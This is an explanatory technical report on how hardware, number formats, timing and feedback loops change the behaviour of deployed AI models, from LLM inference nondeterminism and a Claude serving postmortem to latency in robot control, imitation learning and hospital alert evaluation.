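Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format that many language models use. The next number BF16 can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 makes 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If the computer adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In FP32, the usual 32-bit format, both orders give the same answer.

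Graphics processors (GPUs) split a long sum into parts and add up the parts simultaneously. How they split it depends on the GPU model. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran seven typical matrix multiplications on three NVIDIA GPUs, using 32-bit arithmetic and NVIDIA's standard routines. None of the seven gave identical results on all three GPUs. Where two GPUs differed, 88% to 99% of the numbers in the result differed, though by no more than five millionths of the overall scale.

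The order of addition can also change on a single GPU. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the routines split up their sums according to the batch's size. The same question can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on how busy the server is.

An image classifier usually gives one answer per picture, so such differences rarely matter. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. After one token changes, the rest of the answer can change too. If one step in 1,000 produced a different token, about 10% of 100-token answers and 63% of 1,000-token answers would contain at least one change.

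In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model wrote "know" on one set-up, where it gave that word a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another set-up it wrote "have", which had a probability of 46.65% against 46.64% for "know". In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found that probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably depending on which other requests were in the batch, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. This was true of all four models they tested, on both NVIDIA and Huawei processors. A model that is nearly certain of each token should therefore be less affected, as should one that gives short answers.

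### How much language models' scores vary

To see how these small differences affect test scores, Yuan and colleagues ran four language models on 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The software always picked the most probable token, so in theory every set-up should have given the same answers. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups, in percentage points. AIME'24 has 30 competition mathematics problems, and MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems. The first model, unlike the second, writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers.

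| Model and test | BF16 (16 bits) | FP16 (16 bits, finer steps) | FP32 (32 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME'24 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME'24 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

The figure of 9.15 is partly due to the small size of the test, since each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's score varied by only about 1 point. But the length of its individual answers still varied a great deal in BF16, with an average standard deviation of about 2,800 tokens, compared with 139 in FP32.

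Scores can vary between types of GPU without one type being worse than another, so a score from one set-up is best treated as one draw from a range of possible scores. Yuan and colleagues recommend reporting the average of several runs with error bars, or using 32-bit arithmetic for a single run. Here too, a score for a whole test can hide changes in individual answers. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) argues this for diffusion language models, which refine many words at once instead of writing from left to right.

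Engineers can remove much of the variation by fixing the order of addition. Cooper and colleagues wrote routines that always divide a given sum the same way and avoid the parts of the GPU whose rounding differs between models. With these routines, all seven of their test multiplications gave identical results on the three GPUs. The routines cover the layers that do most of a language model's arithmetic, but not all layers. They make answers repeatable but don't correct errors, so a model that misreads a contract will misread it the same way on every machine.

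In *SysNoise*, quantising OPT language models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters to 8 bits changed their accuracy on four language tests by less than half a point in either direction. These tests ask for short answers, such as the last word of a passage or the more plausible of two endings, so small errors have little room to build up as they could over a long chain of reasoning. The tests also don't check whether a quantised model can find a detail in a long document or still refuses dangerous requests. A company that relies on any of these abilities would have to test the quantised model for it directly.

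### One model, several hosts

Anyone can download an open model, so several companies may offer the same one on different processors, with different number formats and batch sizes, while customers see only the model's name. Fu and colleagues cite a method that compares answers to repeated questions to detect whether a company has substituted a cheaper or less precise version. The 12 set-ups in the study by Yuan and colleagues suggest that customers should expect some differences between companies even without a substitution. A customer who has tested an open model with one company therefore can't assume that another will give the same answers.

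Closed models can also run on several kinds of hardware. Anthropic serves its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and customers can use the models directly or through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Anthropic intended the quality to be the same on every platform, but its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

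Two of the faults involved TPUs. One was a wrong setting on the TPU servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer.

The other began with a mismatch in number formats. The model calculated the probability of each possible token in 16 bits, but the compiler, which translates the program for the TPU, converted some operations to 32 bits. Different parts of the program then identified different tokens as the most probable, and the program sometimes excluded the most probable token. Anthropic had worked around this problem in December 2024. In August, its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed a second fault, in a fast routine for finding the most probable tokens. The routine sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain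 batch sizes and model configurations. The same code worked correctly on ordinary processors.

The third fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, and was unrelated to the type of chip. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so how often customers of the same model were affected depended heavily on the host. Neither TPU fault affected the two outside clouds.

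Anthropic admits that its tests missed the problems users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A test that marks only the final answer can miss a stray Thai word in the middle. The account is the company's own and gives no figure for how much worse the answers were. It still shows that a software update can change a model's behaviour on processors already in use, so a comparison made at installation can become outdated.

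### Comparing the two machines

The firm can measure the effect of the onboard computer without labels by running the same recorded images through both machines and comparing their answers for each image. When the two answers match, they are either both right or both wrong, so the machines' error rates can't differ by more than the share of images on which their answers differ.

Suppose the firm uses 10,000 images from winter nights, about 100 of which contain an obstacle, and the workstation and the onboard computer disagree on ten. Their overall error rates differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. But if all ten disagreements were obstacles that only the workstation finds, the onboard computer would miss an extra 10% of obstacles. Somebody has to look at those ten images to check, which is far less work than labelling 10,000.

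If the machines agree on all 3,000 randomly chosen images, the firm can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than one in 1,000 images of that kind. To make the same claim about images with obstacles, it would need 3,000 images that each contain an obstacle.

The comparison will often show that the hardware hardly matters. In *SysNoise*, switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers changed the image classifiers' accuracy by at most 0.05 points. An effect of that size is negligible beside the 2% of obstacles the detector already misses. With 8-bit numbers, the effect depends on the network and the conversion tool, as the difference between ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 shows, so the firm would have to check.

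If the machines disagree too often, engineers can compare the output of each layer to find where the difference starts. Qiu and colleagues divided the typical error in each layer by the range of that layer's output. When MobileNet v2 ran with the slow, correct routines, this error stayed below 10%. With the fast routines it jumped at the second layer, which led the researchers to the fault. A difference already present at the first layer points to the decoding, resizing or colour conversion. Recording the layer outputs took between 14 and 70 seconds for 8-bit networks on a phone.

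A hardware comparison has to keep everything else the same. Cooper and colleagues noticed that one language model's standard instructions included the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, switching GPUs appeared to change the answers to up to 37.6% of prompts, but the real cause was the date. For a language model on a shared server, engineers should also run the same prompts several times on the same machine to see how much its answers vary.

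This kind of comparison tests only the computer. If neither machine detects a person in the dark, their results match, and the firm learns nothing about how the model will perform in the winter. Recorded files also bypass the route from the live camera to the network, so the comparison would miss any colour or resizing mistake there. With a recording, a slow computer can finish processing one image before the next arrives, but on the site the vehicle keeps moving during processing.

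## How does a change in timing make training data unrepresentative?

When engineers test a detector on recorded images, they score each answer against the image it came from, however long the computer took. On a moving vehicle, the answer describes where things were when the camera took the picture, so a slower computer can make the system worse without changing any of its answers.

The Safety Critical Systems Club distinguishes an algorithm, such as a trained network, from a computation, which also includes the supporting software and hardware. A test on recorded images measures the algorithm, but timing depends on the whole computation.

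### The timing hidden in a data set

Training data have a sampling rate, which is the number of pictures or readings per second. They also have a delay between each reading and the label or action that goes with it. In labelled photographs the delay is zero, because the label describes the scene at the moment of exposure. Data from several sensors also have an alignment, which is how far apart in time the readings in each example are. A new processor, network or workload can change all three. For example, a slow processor may skip every second picture, and a busy network may hold up the camera's data for longer than the radar's.

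Suppose the construction firm also fits its detector to a truck that drives along a haul road at 15 metres per second. On the truck's first computer, the answer arrives 50 milliseconds after the exposure, when the truck has moved 0.75 metres. On a cheaper computer, this latency is 200 milliseconds, and the truck moves 3 metres. If the detector correctly places a person 20 metres ahead at the moment of exposure, he is only 17 metres ahead when the cheaper computer's answer arrives. A braking rule that allows for 0.75 metres of movement will overestimate the remaining distance by 2.25 metres.

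The truck also has a model that estimates speed by comparing successive pictures. Its training data had 10 pictures a second, so when the truck drove at 15 metres per second, a parked van came 1.5 metres closer between pictures. The new computer can process only 5 pictures a second, so the van now comes 3 metres closer each time, which in the training data meant 30 metres per second. If the van is 60 metres away, the model predicts a collision in 2 seconds instead of 4, and the truck brakes too early. A faster camera would be more dangerous, because at 20 pictures a second the model would estimate 7.5 metres per second and predict a collision in 8 seconds, so the truck could brake too late.

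The timing can become irregular, which engineers call jitter, even if the average rate stays the same. If the gaps between pictures alternate from 50 to 150 milliseconds, there are still 10 pictures a second, but the estimated speed jumps between 7.5 and 22.5 metres per second.

Poor alignment in time can make two sensors place the same object in different positions. Suppose the truck is turning at 10 degrees per second and the camera's pictures start to arrive 150 milliseconds later than before, while the radar's readings arrive as usual. The two views are now 1.5 degrees further apart than in training. At 40 metres that is about a metre, which is enough for the system to match a person's radar echo with the empty road beside him.

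If the detector's task is to report where a person is now, a longer delay causes concept shift, because the same picture has a different correct answer. A lower picture rate also causes concept shift, because a movement of 3 metres between pictures corresponds to a lower speed, and it causes covariate shift, because large movements between pictures become more common. Comparing individual pictures from before and after would not reveal the longer delay or the lower picture rate.

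### Marking an answer when it arrives

*Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) proposed a test that includes the delay. The test plays a video at normal speed and, at every frame, compares the detector's most recent output with the true positions of objects at that moment. The researchers used street videos with 30 frames a second and detectors that other teams had already trained. The score, average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how well the detector's boxes overlap the real objects.

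| Set-up | Time per picture | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate detector, marked against the picture it processed | 700 ms | 38.0 |
| The same detector, marked when its answer arrives | 700 ms | 6.2 |
| Fast detector that works on very small pictures | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Best compromise between speed and accuracy | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| The same, with better timing of when to start | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| The same, with forecasts of where objects will be | 57 ms | 16.7 |
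| The same, with larger pictures | 93 ms | 17.8 |

The same network gives the same answers in the first two rows, so the fall from 38.0 to 6.2 is due entirely to lateness. Small objects were affected most, with a fall from 17.0 to 0.9, perhaps because a small box soon stops overlapping an object that has moved.

A detector can sometimes give a more up-to-date answer by waiting for the next frame than by starting at once. If it finishes its previous work just before a new frame is due, the latest available frame is already almost 33 milliseconds old.

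The scores depend on the hardware, which was a single graphics card that is now old. Simulating an unlimited number of cards raised the best score only to 20.3, and the researchers concluded that the difficulty would remain on any hardware. But extra cards only let the system work on more pictures at once, while a faster card would finish each picture sooner. A modern processor may therefore raise the score more than this simulation suggests.

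Later work built the delay into training. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) notes that when a detector always finishes processing a frame before the next one arrives, the test always compares its answer with that next frame. Engineers can therefore train it to predict one frame ahead. The training data are then adequate only for the planned delay. *DaDe* (2022) warns that such a detector can fail badly when processing takes longer, because it can predict only the next frame.

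### Delay in learned robot control

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into a short sequence of robot movements. Standard tests of these models often leave out delay. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) explains that RoboTwin, a widely used simulator, pauses the simulated world while the model computes, so a slow model scores as well as a fast one.

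In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three such models with delays from 0 to 250 milliseconds, running 200 simulated attempts for each condition. The models had learned from demonstrations in which nothing moved except the robot and what it handled. When the target was almost still, a delay of 200 milliseconds changed the success rate of one model, π0.5, by only a few percentage points. When the target moved at 10 centimetres per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds cut π0.5's success rate at setting a bowl on a plate from 71.5% to 40.5%. Its success rate at picking up a moving bowl fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%.

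The delay makes the robot act on an old picture, and in the usual arrangement the robot also stands still while it waits for the next set of movements. The plate moves 2 centimetres in 200 milliseconds, and the bowl has to land within 3 centimetres of the plate's centre, so a picture that old can use up most of the allowed error. Dropping a package into a moving basket 12 centimetres wide requires less precision, but the arm has to keep up with the basket, which it can't do while standing still.

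A robot can avoid the pauses by carrying out movements it has already planned while the model computes the next ones. In the basket task, with a 200-millisecond delay, this raised π0.5's success from 48.5% to 81.5% and a second model's from 57% to 92%. The third model improved only from 30% to 32%. Even before any delay was added, placing the almost motionless basket in unfamiliar positions had cut that model's success from about 97% in the original layouts to 52%.

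Wen and colleagues found that a delay makes a task harder in much the same way as a faster target does. They predict the success rate by multiplying the target's speed by

λ = 1 + a × (extra age of the picture ÷ usual age) + b × (time waiting ÷ time moving),

and reading off the success rate measured at that higher speed with no delay. For π0.5 and the plate, a is 0.33 and b is 0.32. Even without a delay, the robot carries out five movements from each picture, so the picture is on average 100 milliseconds old when the robot acts on it. A delay of 100 milliseconds doubles that age and adds 100 milliseconds of waiting to every 250 of movement, so

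λ = 1 + 0.33 × 1 + 0.32 × 0.4 ≈ 1.46.

A plate moving at 10 centimetres per second should then be about as hard to hit as one moving at 14.6 centimetres per second with no delay. The formula's predictions for π0.5 had a typical error of 5.7 percentage points at delays that were not used to fit it. Engineers can therefore reuse some old measurements after changing the computer, if they have also tested the robot with at least one delay. The formula worked less well for the model that was sensitive to starting positions.

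These results come from simulations of four tasks, chosen partly because moving the target makes them harder. The researchers also tried one model on a real robot arm, with five attempts per condition. The model never failed when the objects were still. With a small bag moving at 2 centimetres per second, raising the delay from 267 to 467 milliseconds cut its successes from three in five to none. Five attempts are too few for reliable percentages, but the drop is in the same direction as in the simulations.

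Other tests on real robots also show that waiting can make a robot fail when its target is moving. In *RAPAC-DP* (2026), a robot that paused for each answer picked up vegetables in 86.7% of attempts but never managed to pick up a cube from a moving conveyor. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, a method trained to allow for delay succeeded in 73.3% of attempts at the conveyor task. A rival method that left the original model unchanged did slightly better on that task (76.7%) but worse on average over three tasks (70.0%, compared with 76.7% for the trained method). When the delay was 450 milliseconds, the trained method's average lead grew from 6.7 to 31.1 percentage points.

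### Stable answers and missed deadlines

Quantising a model usually makes it faster, but other programs running on the same computer can cancel the gain. *When Correct Outputs Aren't Enough* (Swami, 2026) describes an experiment on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small NVIDIA board for robots and devices. Swami ran an image-recognition network on the board's GPU and then on its CPU, while other programs kept the board busy. Each answer had to arrive within 100 milliseconds. The table gives the latency in milliseconds, with some figures from his preprint, *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026). One answer in 100 took longer than the time in the last column.

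| Other work on the board | GPU, average | CPU, average | CPU, slowest 1% took longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 14.5 | 18.6 |
| CPU 25% busy | 10.6 | 33.4 | 111.4 |
| CPU 75% busy | 10.6 | 73.7 | 122.1 |
| CPU, memory, disk and radio all busy | 10.6 | 104.0 | 165.1 |

Across 107,500 answers, the probability the network gave to any category stayed within 2.5 percentage points of its value on the idle board, so an accuracy test would not have revealed a problem. Average latency could also mislead. When the CPU was a quarter busy, the average was a third of the limit, but more than one answer in 100 was late.

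The trade-press article's author describes himself as an independent researcher. Its chart shows the CPU passing 100 milliseconds at the 75th percentile under the combined load, so about a quarter of the answers were late. The article understates this result by warning that one answer in 100 would break the control loop. It attributes the difference between the two processors mainly to the GPU's protected access to memory. The preprint is more cautious about this explanation, because the two versions also used different software and number formats, and Swami timed more of the process on the GPU than on the CPU.

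A follow-up raises doubts about the exact figures. Swami and Chougule (2026), in *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems*, ran the same type of network on the CPU of a Jetson Orin Nano. With no other load, the network took 171 milliseconds on average, almost 12 times as long as in the first experiment. Even then, it would have missed most 100-millisecond deadlines.

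*Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) independently supports the claim that sharing a chip causes lateness. It studied the DGX Spark, a desktop machine whose CPU and GPU share one memory. Routine robot tasks on the CPU, such as mapping nearby obstacles, took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long when a language model ran on the GPU. The same tasks did not slow down on a server whose GPU has its own memory. The paper doesn't test whether the tasks' answers stay the same, but a program that merely waits for memory still does the same arithmetic.

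### Why the worst case is hard to establish

The worst-case execution time of a program is the longest it can take on a given machine, for any permitted input and any starting state of the machine. Engineers who know it can show that the program will always meet a deadline. They can try to derive it from the program's instructions and a model of the processor, or estimate it by running the program many times and adding a safety margin to the longest time they see. Only a derivation can prove a limit, and the proof depends on the accuracy of the processor model.

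The network's own processing time is often easier to predict, because many networks do the same number of multiplications for every picture. The time taken by later steps may depend on the scene. *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (2026) reports an average of 296 milliseconds for a driving computer, and the truck would travel 4.4 metres in that time. The paper reports that processing time can grow with the number of objects and lanes, and it gives no strict upper limit. A data set from quiet roads could therefore be unrepresentative of the computer's workload on busier roads, as well as of the scenery.

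On a shared processor, the time also depends on what the other programs are doing. Two programs may request data from memory at once, or one may push the other's data out of the fast memory near the processor. Heat can lower the clock speed. Zhang and Ma note that the DGX Spark has no counters for the memory traffic each program causes, so engineers can't directly measure the traffic they need to limit.

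Testing alone can miss rare late answers. In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) looked for the highest rate at which a network could run without a late answer. They accepted a rate if three further batches of 1,000 runs produced no late answers. As in the comparison of the firm's two machines, 3,000 clean results put the frequency of late answers below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, provided the runs are independent. At 10 answers a second, that still allows about one late answer every 100 seconds. Late answers may also come in clusters, for example when another program starts up, which makes the evidence weaker.

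Separating the programs makes their timing easier to predict. Some large NVIDIA processors can be divided into parts with their own computing units and memory, but Martín and colleagues explain that the small Jetson boards can't. Programs on those boards can reserve computing units but still share memory. Zhang and Ma found that cutting a language model from 48 units to 8 did little to help the CPU tasks. They had more success with a scheduler that releases the language model's work in small pieces when the CPU tasks have time to spare, which kept missed deadlines below a target of 2%. That is far from a worst-case guarantee, since a 2% rate would mean one missed deadline every 2.5 seconds for a task that runs 20 times a second.

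Engineers can also give each task a fixed time slot long enough for its worst case. *Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework for DNN-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving System on Tile-based Accelerators* (2026) uses this approach as a point of comparison. If a task usually takes 40 milliseconds but has a slot of 200, its part of the processor usually sits idle for 160 of them. The worst case also has to allow for delays caused by memory traffic from tasks in other parts of the chip.

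### What the remedies leave uncovered

Engineers can include varied delays in training. In *Asynchronous Robot Policies* (2026), each training example pairs the current picture with a second one from the same demonstration, which represents what the model's slower part would have processed. With probability p₀, both pictures are from the same moment. Otherwise, the second picture is older by between 1 frame and a set maximum, with each delay equally likely. If p₀ is 20% and the maximum is 8 frames, each delay from 1 to 8 frames occurs in 10% of the examples. The model also receives the delay as an input, so it can learn to respond differently to older pictures.

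This method needs no new recordings if the old ones are continuous video. If the firm kept only separate photographs, it has no earlier frames to pair them with. Training with delays of up to 8 frames also doesn't cover a delay of 12. The *RAPAC-DP* tests used only delays within its training range, so the results don't show what happens beyond it. And if nothing moved in the demonstrations, old pictures of the scene look much like new ones, so the model can't learn how far a moving object travels during the delay.

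Time stamps let the software calculate how old each picture is. The speed model on the truck could then divide the distance moved by the real interval between pictures, and get 15 metres per second at either picture rate. The software could also correct the detector's answer for the truck's own movement, which it can measure, but it has to forecast other people's movement. In the test by Li and colleagues, forecasts that assumed fairly steady movement raised the score from 13.0 to 16.7, but such a forecast fails for someone who suddenly steps into the road. An inaccurate clock also makes the calculated age wrong. So does stamping a picture when it reaches the computer instead of at exposure, because that leaves out the time spent in the camera and the network. Time stamps also can't replace pictures the camera never took.

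A deadline with a safe fallback limits the harm when an answer is late. For example, the truck might brake whenever 100 milliseconds pass without a new answer. It travels 1.5 metres in that time, and if it slows by 5 metres per second every second, it needs another 22.5 metres to stop. The truck must therefore start braking while it still has enough room, and where it is safe to stop. The fallback must also be rare, because the truck could hardly drive if a quarter of the answers were late, as they were on the busy CPU in Swami's experiment. The software also needs to check the age of each picture, because answers based on old pictures can still arrive on time and pass the deadline check.

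The overload may also affect the program that checks the deadline. Swami and Chougule had the board switch an electrical signal on and off around each answer and recorded the signal with a separate instrument. In three runs with heavy disk writing, the board's log showed all 100 answers as normal, while the instrument captured about 60 of the signals in one run and none in the other two. In at least one of the runs, the fault may have been in the computer that recorded the signals, so this doesn't prove that the board's log was wrong. It is still a reason to run the deadline check on a separate device with its own clock and a direct connection to the brakes.

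## Why can data gathered before a model is put in control mislead afterwards?

A model's late or wrong answer does no harm while engineers only record it, but it can cause harm once the brakes or steering act on it. Giving a model control can also make its old data misleading, even if the site, season, computer and timing stay the same, because the model's actions now determine what the camera records next, where previously a human driver's did.

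Suppose the construction firm wants the truck on its haul road to steer itself. Engineers record an experienced driver for several weeks, saving 10 pictures of the road a second and the steering wheel's position at each one. They then train a model to turn the wheel as he did. He keeps to the middle of the lane, so almost every picture shows the road from there. When the model takes over, it turns slightly too far left at a bend. The next picture shows the road from nearer the left edge, a view the recordings hardly include, so the model's own steering has caused covariate shift. Its next steering adjustment is less reliable and may take the truck further left.

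### How small errors add up

Imitation learning trains a system to copy an expert's actions. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats recordings of the expert as ordinary labelled examples. The result is a policy, a rule that chooses an action based on what the system observes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) compares two ways of training a policy.

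Let T be the number of steps in a task, and let each step cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let e be the rate at which the policy departs from the expert's choice, measured in situations that the expert gets into. Compared with the expert, the policy's extra cost is at most

eT².

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal argument for the T² in the bound. The first error comes at step t with probability e(1 − e)^(t−1). If the policy never recovers, it loses that step and all later ones, T − t + 1 in total. For the truck, T = 1,000 steps is 100 seconds of driving, or 1.5 kilometres. If e = 0.0001, the chance of at least one error is about 9.5%, and an error spoils about half of the drive on average, so the expected loss is about 48 steps. The general upper bound, eT², is 100.

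The second bound applies to a policy that has error rate e in the situations it reaches itself. Its extra cost is at most

ueT,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a wrong action costs only the step on which it happens, u is 1. If the driver would need two seconds to bring the truck back to the middle, u could be 20. The table shows both bounds for e = 0.0001.

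| Steps | Distance | Trained on the expert's situations (eT²) | Trained on its own as well, u = 1 | Trained on its own as well, u = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 m | 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 km | 100 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 15 km | 10,000 | 1 | 20 |

These are upper bounds, and a particular truck might do far better. Some tasks do reach a cost of order eT², but a truck whose wheels tend to straighten themselves may drift back to the middle of the road after a mistake. The second bound's advantage also depends on mistakes being recoverable. On a road beside a steep drop, one wrong turn could spoil the rest of the drive however good the expert is, in which case u is close to T and the advantage disappears. The value of e may also differ between the two cases, because a policy that must handle the edges of the road as well as the middle has more to learn.

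### Adding the model's own mistakes to the data

More recordings of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a simple model to steer a kart in a video game, on a track that floats in space. When the model learned only by copying a human expert's recorded laps, the kart kept falling off at about the same rate however many laps the expert recorded. The laps were all much alike, and few showed how to recover from a mistake.

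Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and engineers train a policy on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task, and the system records the situations it gets into.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of those situations.
4. Engineers add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

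With about one lap of new data per round, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never fell off after 15. With an earlier method that mixed several policies at random, it still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

A similar gap appeared in Super Mario Bros. The expert, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the cloned policy had no examples of standing right against one and often got stuck there. DAgger's policy also got stuck at first, but DAgger then added those moments to its training data, labeled with the right action.

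The gain is smaller when a model's output barely affects its later inputs. In a handwriting test, the model read a word letter by letter and used its previous answer as a clue to the next. It got 83.6% of the letters right with ordinary training and 85.5% with DAgger. Most of the input was the image of the current letter, which earlier mistakes could not change.

DAgger's guarantee requires that some policy of the chosen type can do well across all the situations collected, and that the learning method approaches the performance of the best such policy as rounds accumulate. With finite data, the basic proof requires a number of recorded runs that grows with T², which would be on the order of a million for a task of 1,000 steps. Ross and colleagues suggest that a finer analysis might reduce this to roughly the order of T. The kart needed 15 laps, so the theory is a poor guide to how much data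 a real project needs.

Collecting the data is difficult when the system is a truck, because somebody has to let a half-trained model drive it. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) points out that constant switching between the policy and the expert makes the system oscillate, which makes it hard for experts to give good corrections. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the expert decides when to take over and when to hand back control. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, another variant, ThriftyDAgger, calls in the expert only in situations that look unfamiliar or risky. This saves the expert's time, but the expert won't be called in if the model doesn't recognise a situation as risky.

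### What newer theory has changed

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* had already proved that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid error that grows with T², even if it can question the expert while it learns. This complicated the view that recordings of an expert are much less useful than an expert who can be consulted, which the difference between T² and T had seemed to show.

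Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that recordings alone can be enough to get growth in proportion to T. They train the model with the log loss, which gives a larger penalty when the model assigned less probability to the expert's action. Summed over a recording, this loss measures how improbable the model makes the whole drive, rather than only the share of steps it gets wrong. The result assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that one policy serves every step, and that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. For a model of given complexity, the number of recordings then limits the chance that the model departs from the expert anywhere in a drive, regardless of the drive's length.

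The extra cost is at most T times that chance. In the example above, the chance was 9.5%, which gives a ceiling of 95, close to the old one. With enough recordings to cut the chance to 0.1%, the ceiling for a drive of 1,000 steps falls to 1. The older bound is still correct for a given e, but longer recordings contain more information, which a good learner can use to reduce e. Foster and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, questioning the expert can't improve on this in general. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between learner and expert did not grow with the length of the task.

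Later papers identify cases where these assumptions fail. The truck's driver feels the wheels slip and hears the engine, but the model has only pictures, so there may be no setting of its parameters that reproduces what he does. Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, compare the error of a learner that can't represent its expert's policy with the error of the best policy it could have learned. They prove that for cloning methods that predict one step at a time, the ratio of the first error to the second can grow at least in proportion to T.

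Being able to question the expert can make such a learner's job easier. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner that can ask about the situations it reaches itself only has to be able to represent how good each action would be if the expert took over afterwards. This is sometimes much simpler than copying the expert's choices. In general, no method can learn from recordings alone under this weaker requirement. In the paper's simulations, the method based on this idea beat both cloning and DAgger, with the largest advantage when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

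Steering raises a further problem because a wheel can turn by any amount. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the error of a simple, smooth policy can grow exponentially with T, even in a system that would settle down on its own after a disturbance. An error that grows by 1% at each step is about 21,000 times its original size after 1,000 steps. Exponential growth is again a worst case, and the walking robot's movements were continuous too. In the researchers' simulations, policies that choose several actions at a time were less affected. Varied demonstrations also help, so the firm might ask its driver to start some recordings away from the middle of the lane and steer back.

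Experts also make mistakes. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that the expert acts at random on a small share of steps, and that the learner should do as well as the expert would without these mistakes. If the share is 1%, only about one recording in 23,000 gets through 1,000 steps without a mistake. They prove that the number of recordings needed can also grow exponentially with the number of steps, T. If the learner can ask the same imperfect expert what to do in the situations it reaches itself, the number of rounds needed grows at most with T².

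Recordings of an expert can therefore be adequate for training a model that will be in control, but this depends on the model, the expert and the task. None of these can be inferred from an error rate measured while the expert was in control.

### When a warning prevents the event it predicted

A model that controls nothing directly can still change its later data if people act on its predictions. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. While nobody sees the alerts, 60 of those patients deteriorate, along with 20 of the other 900. The hospital then shows the alerts to its doctors, who treat everyone flagged and prevent half of the deteriorations.

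| | Nobody sees the alerts | Doctors act on the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Share of alerts that prove right | 60% | 30% |
| Share of deteriorations that the model flagged | 75% | 60% |

The model gives the same patients the same scores, and 30 fewer people deteriorate. But the hospital's records make the model look much worse, because an alert looks false when treatment prevents the deterioration it predicted, and if treatment always worked, every alert would look false.

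Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured this effect by simulation. They took a published hospital model and simulated treating the patients it flagged, with some treatments preventing the predicted event. As treatment became more common and more effective, the model's AUROC fell sharply although its true performance stayed the same. In a second simulation, the alerts raised the probability of treatment by 0.16. This made the measured share of events the model caught about 40% too low in relative terms, and the measured share of alerts that were correct about 65% too low.

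Their correction adds back the events that treatment prevented. In the example above, adding 30 to the 30 flagged patients who deteriorated restores the original 60%. Nobody sees what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment, so the researchers estimate the number of prevented events with a causal model of the treatment's effect. The model has to account for every reason why sicker patients are more likely to get treatment. In simulations, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones, but the researchers note that nobody can fully test on real patients whether the model meets this requirement. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient or hospital stay.

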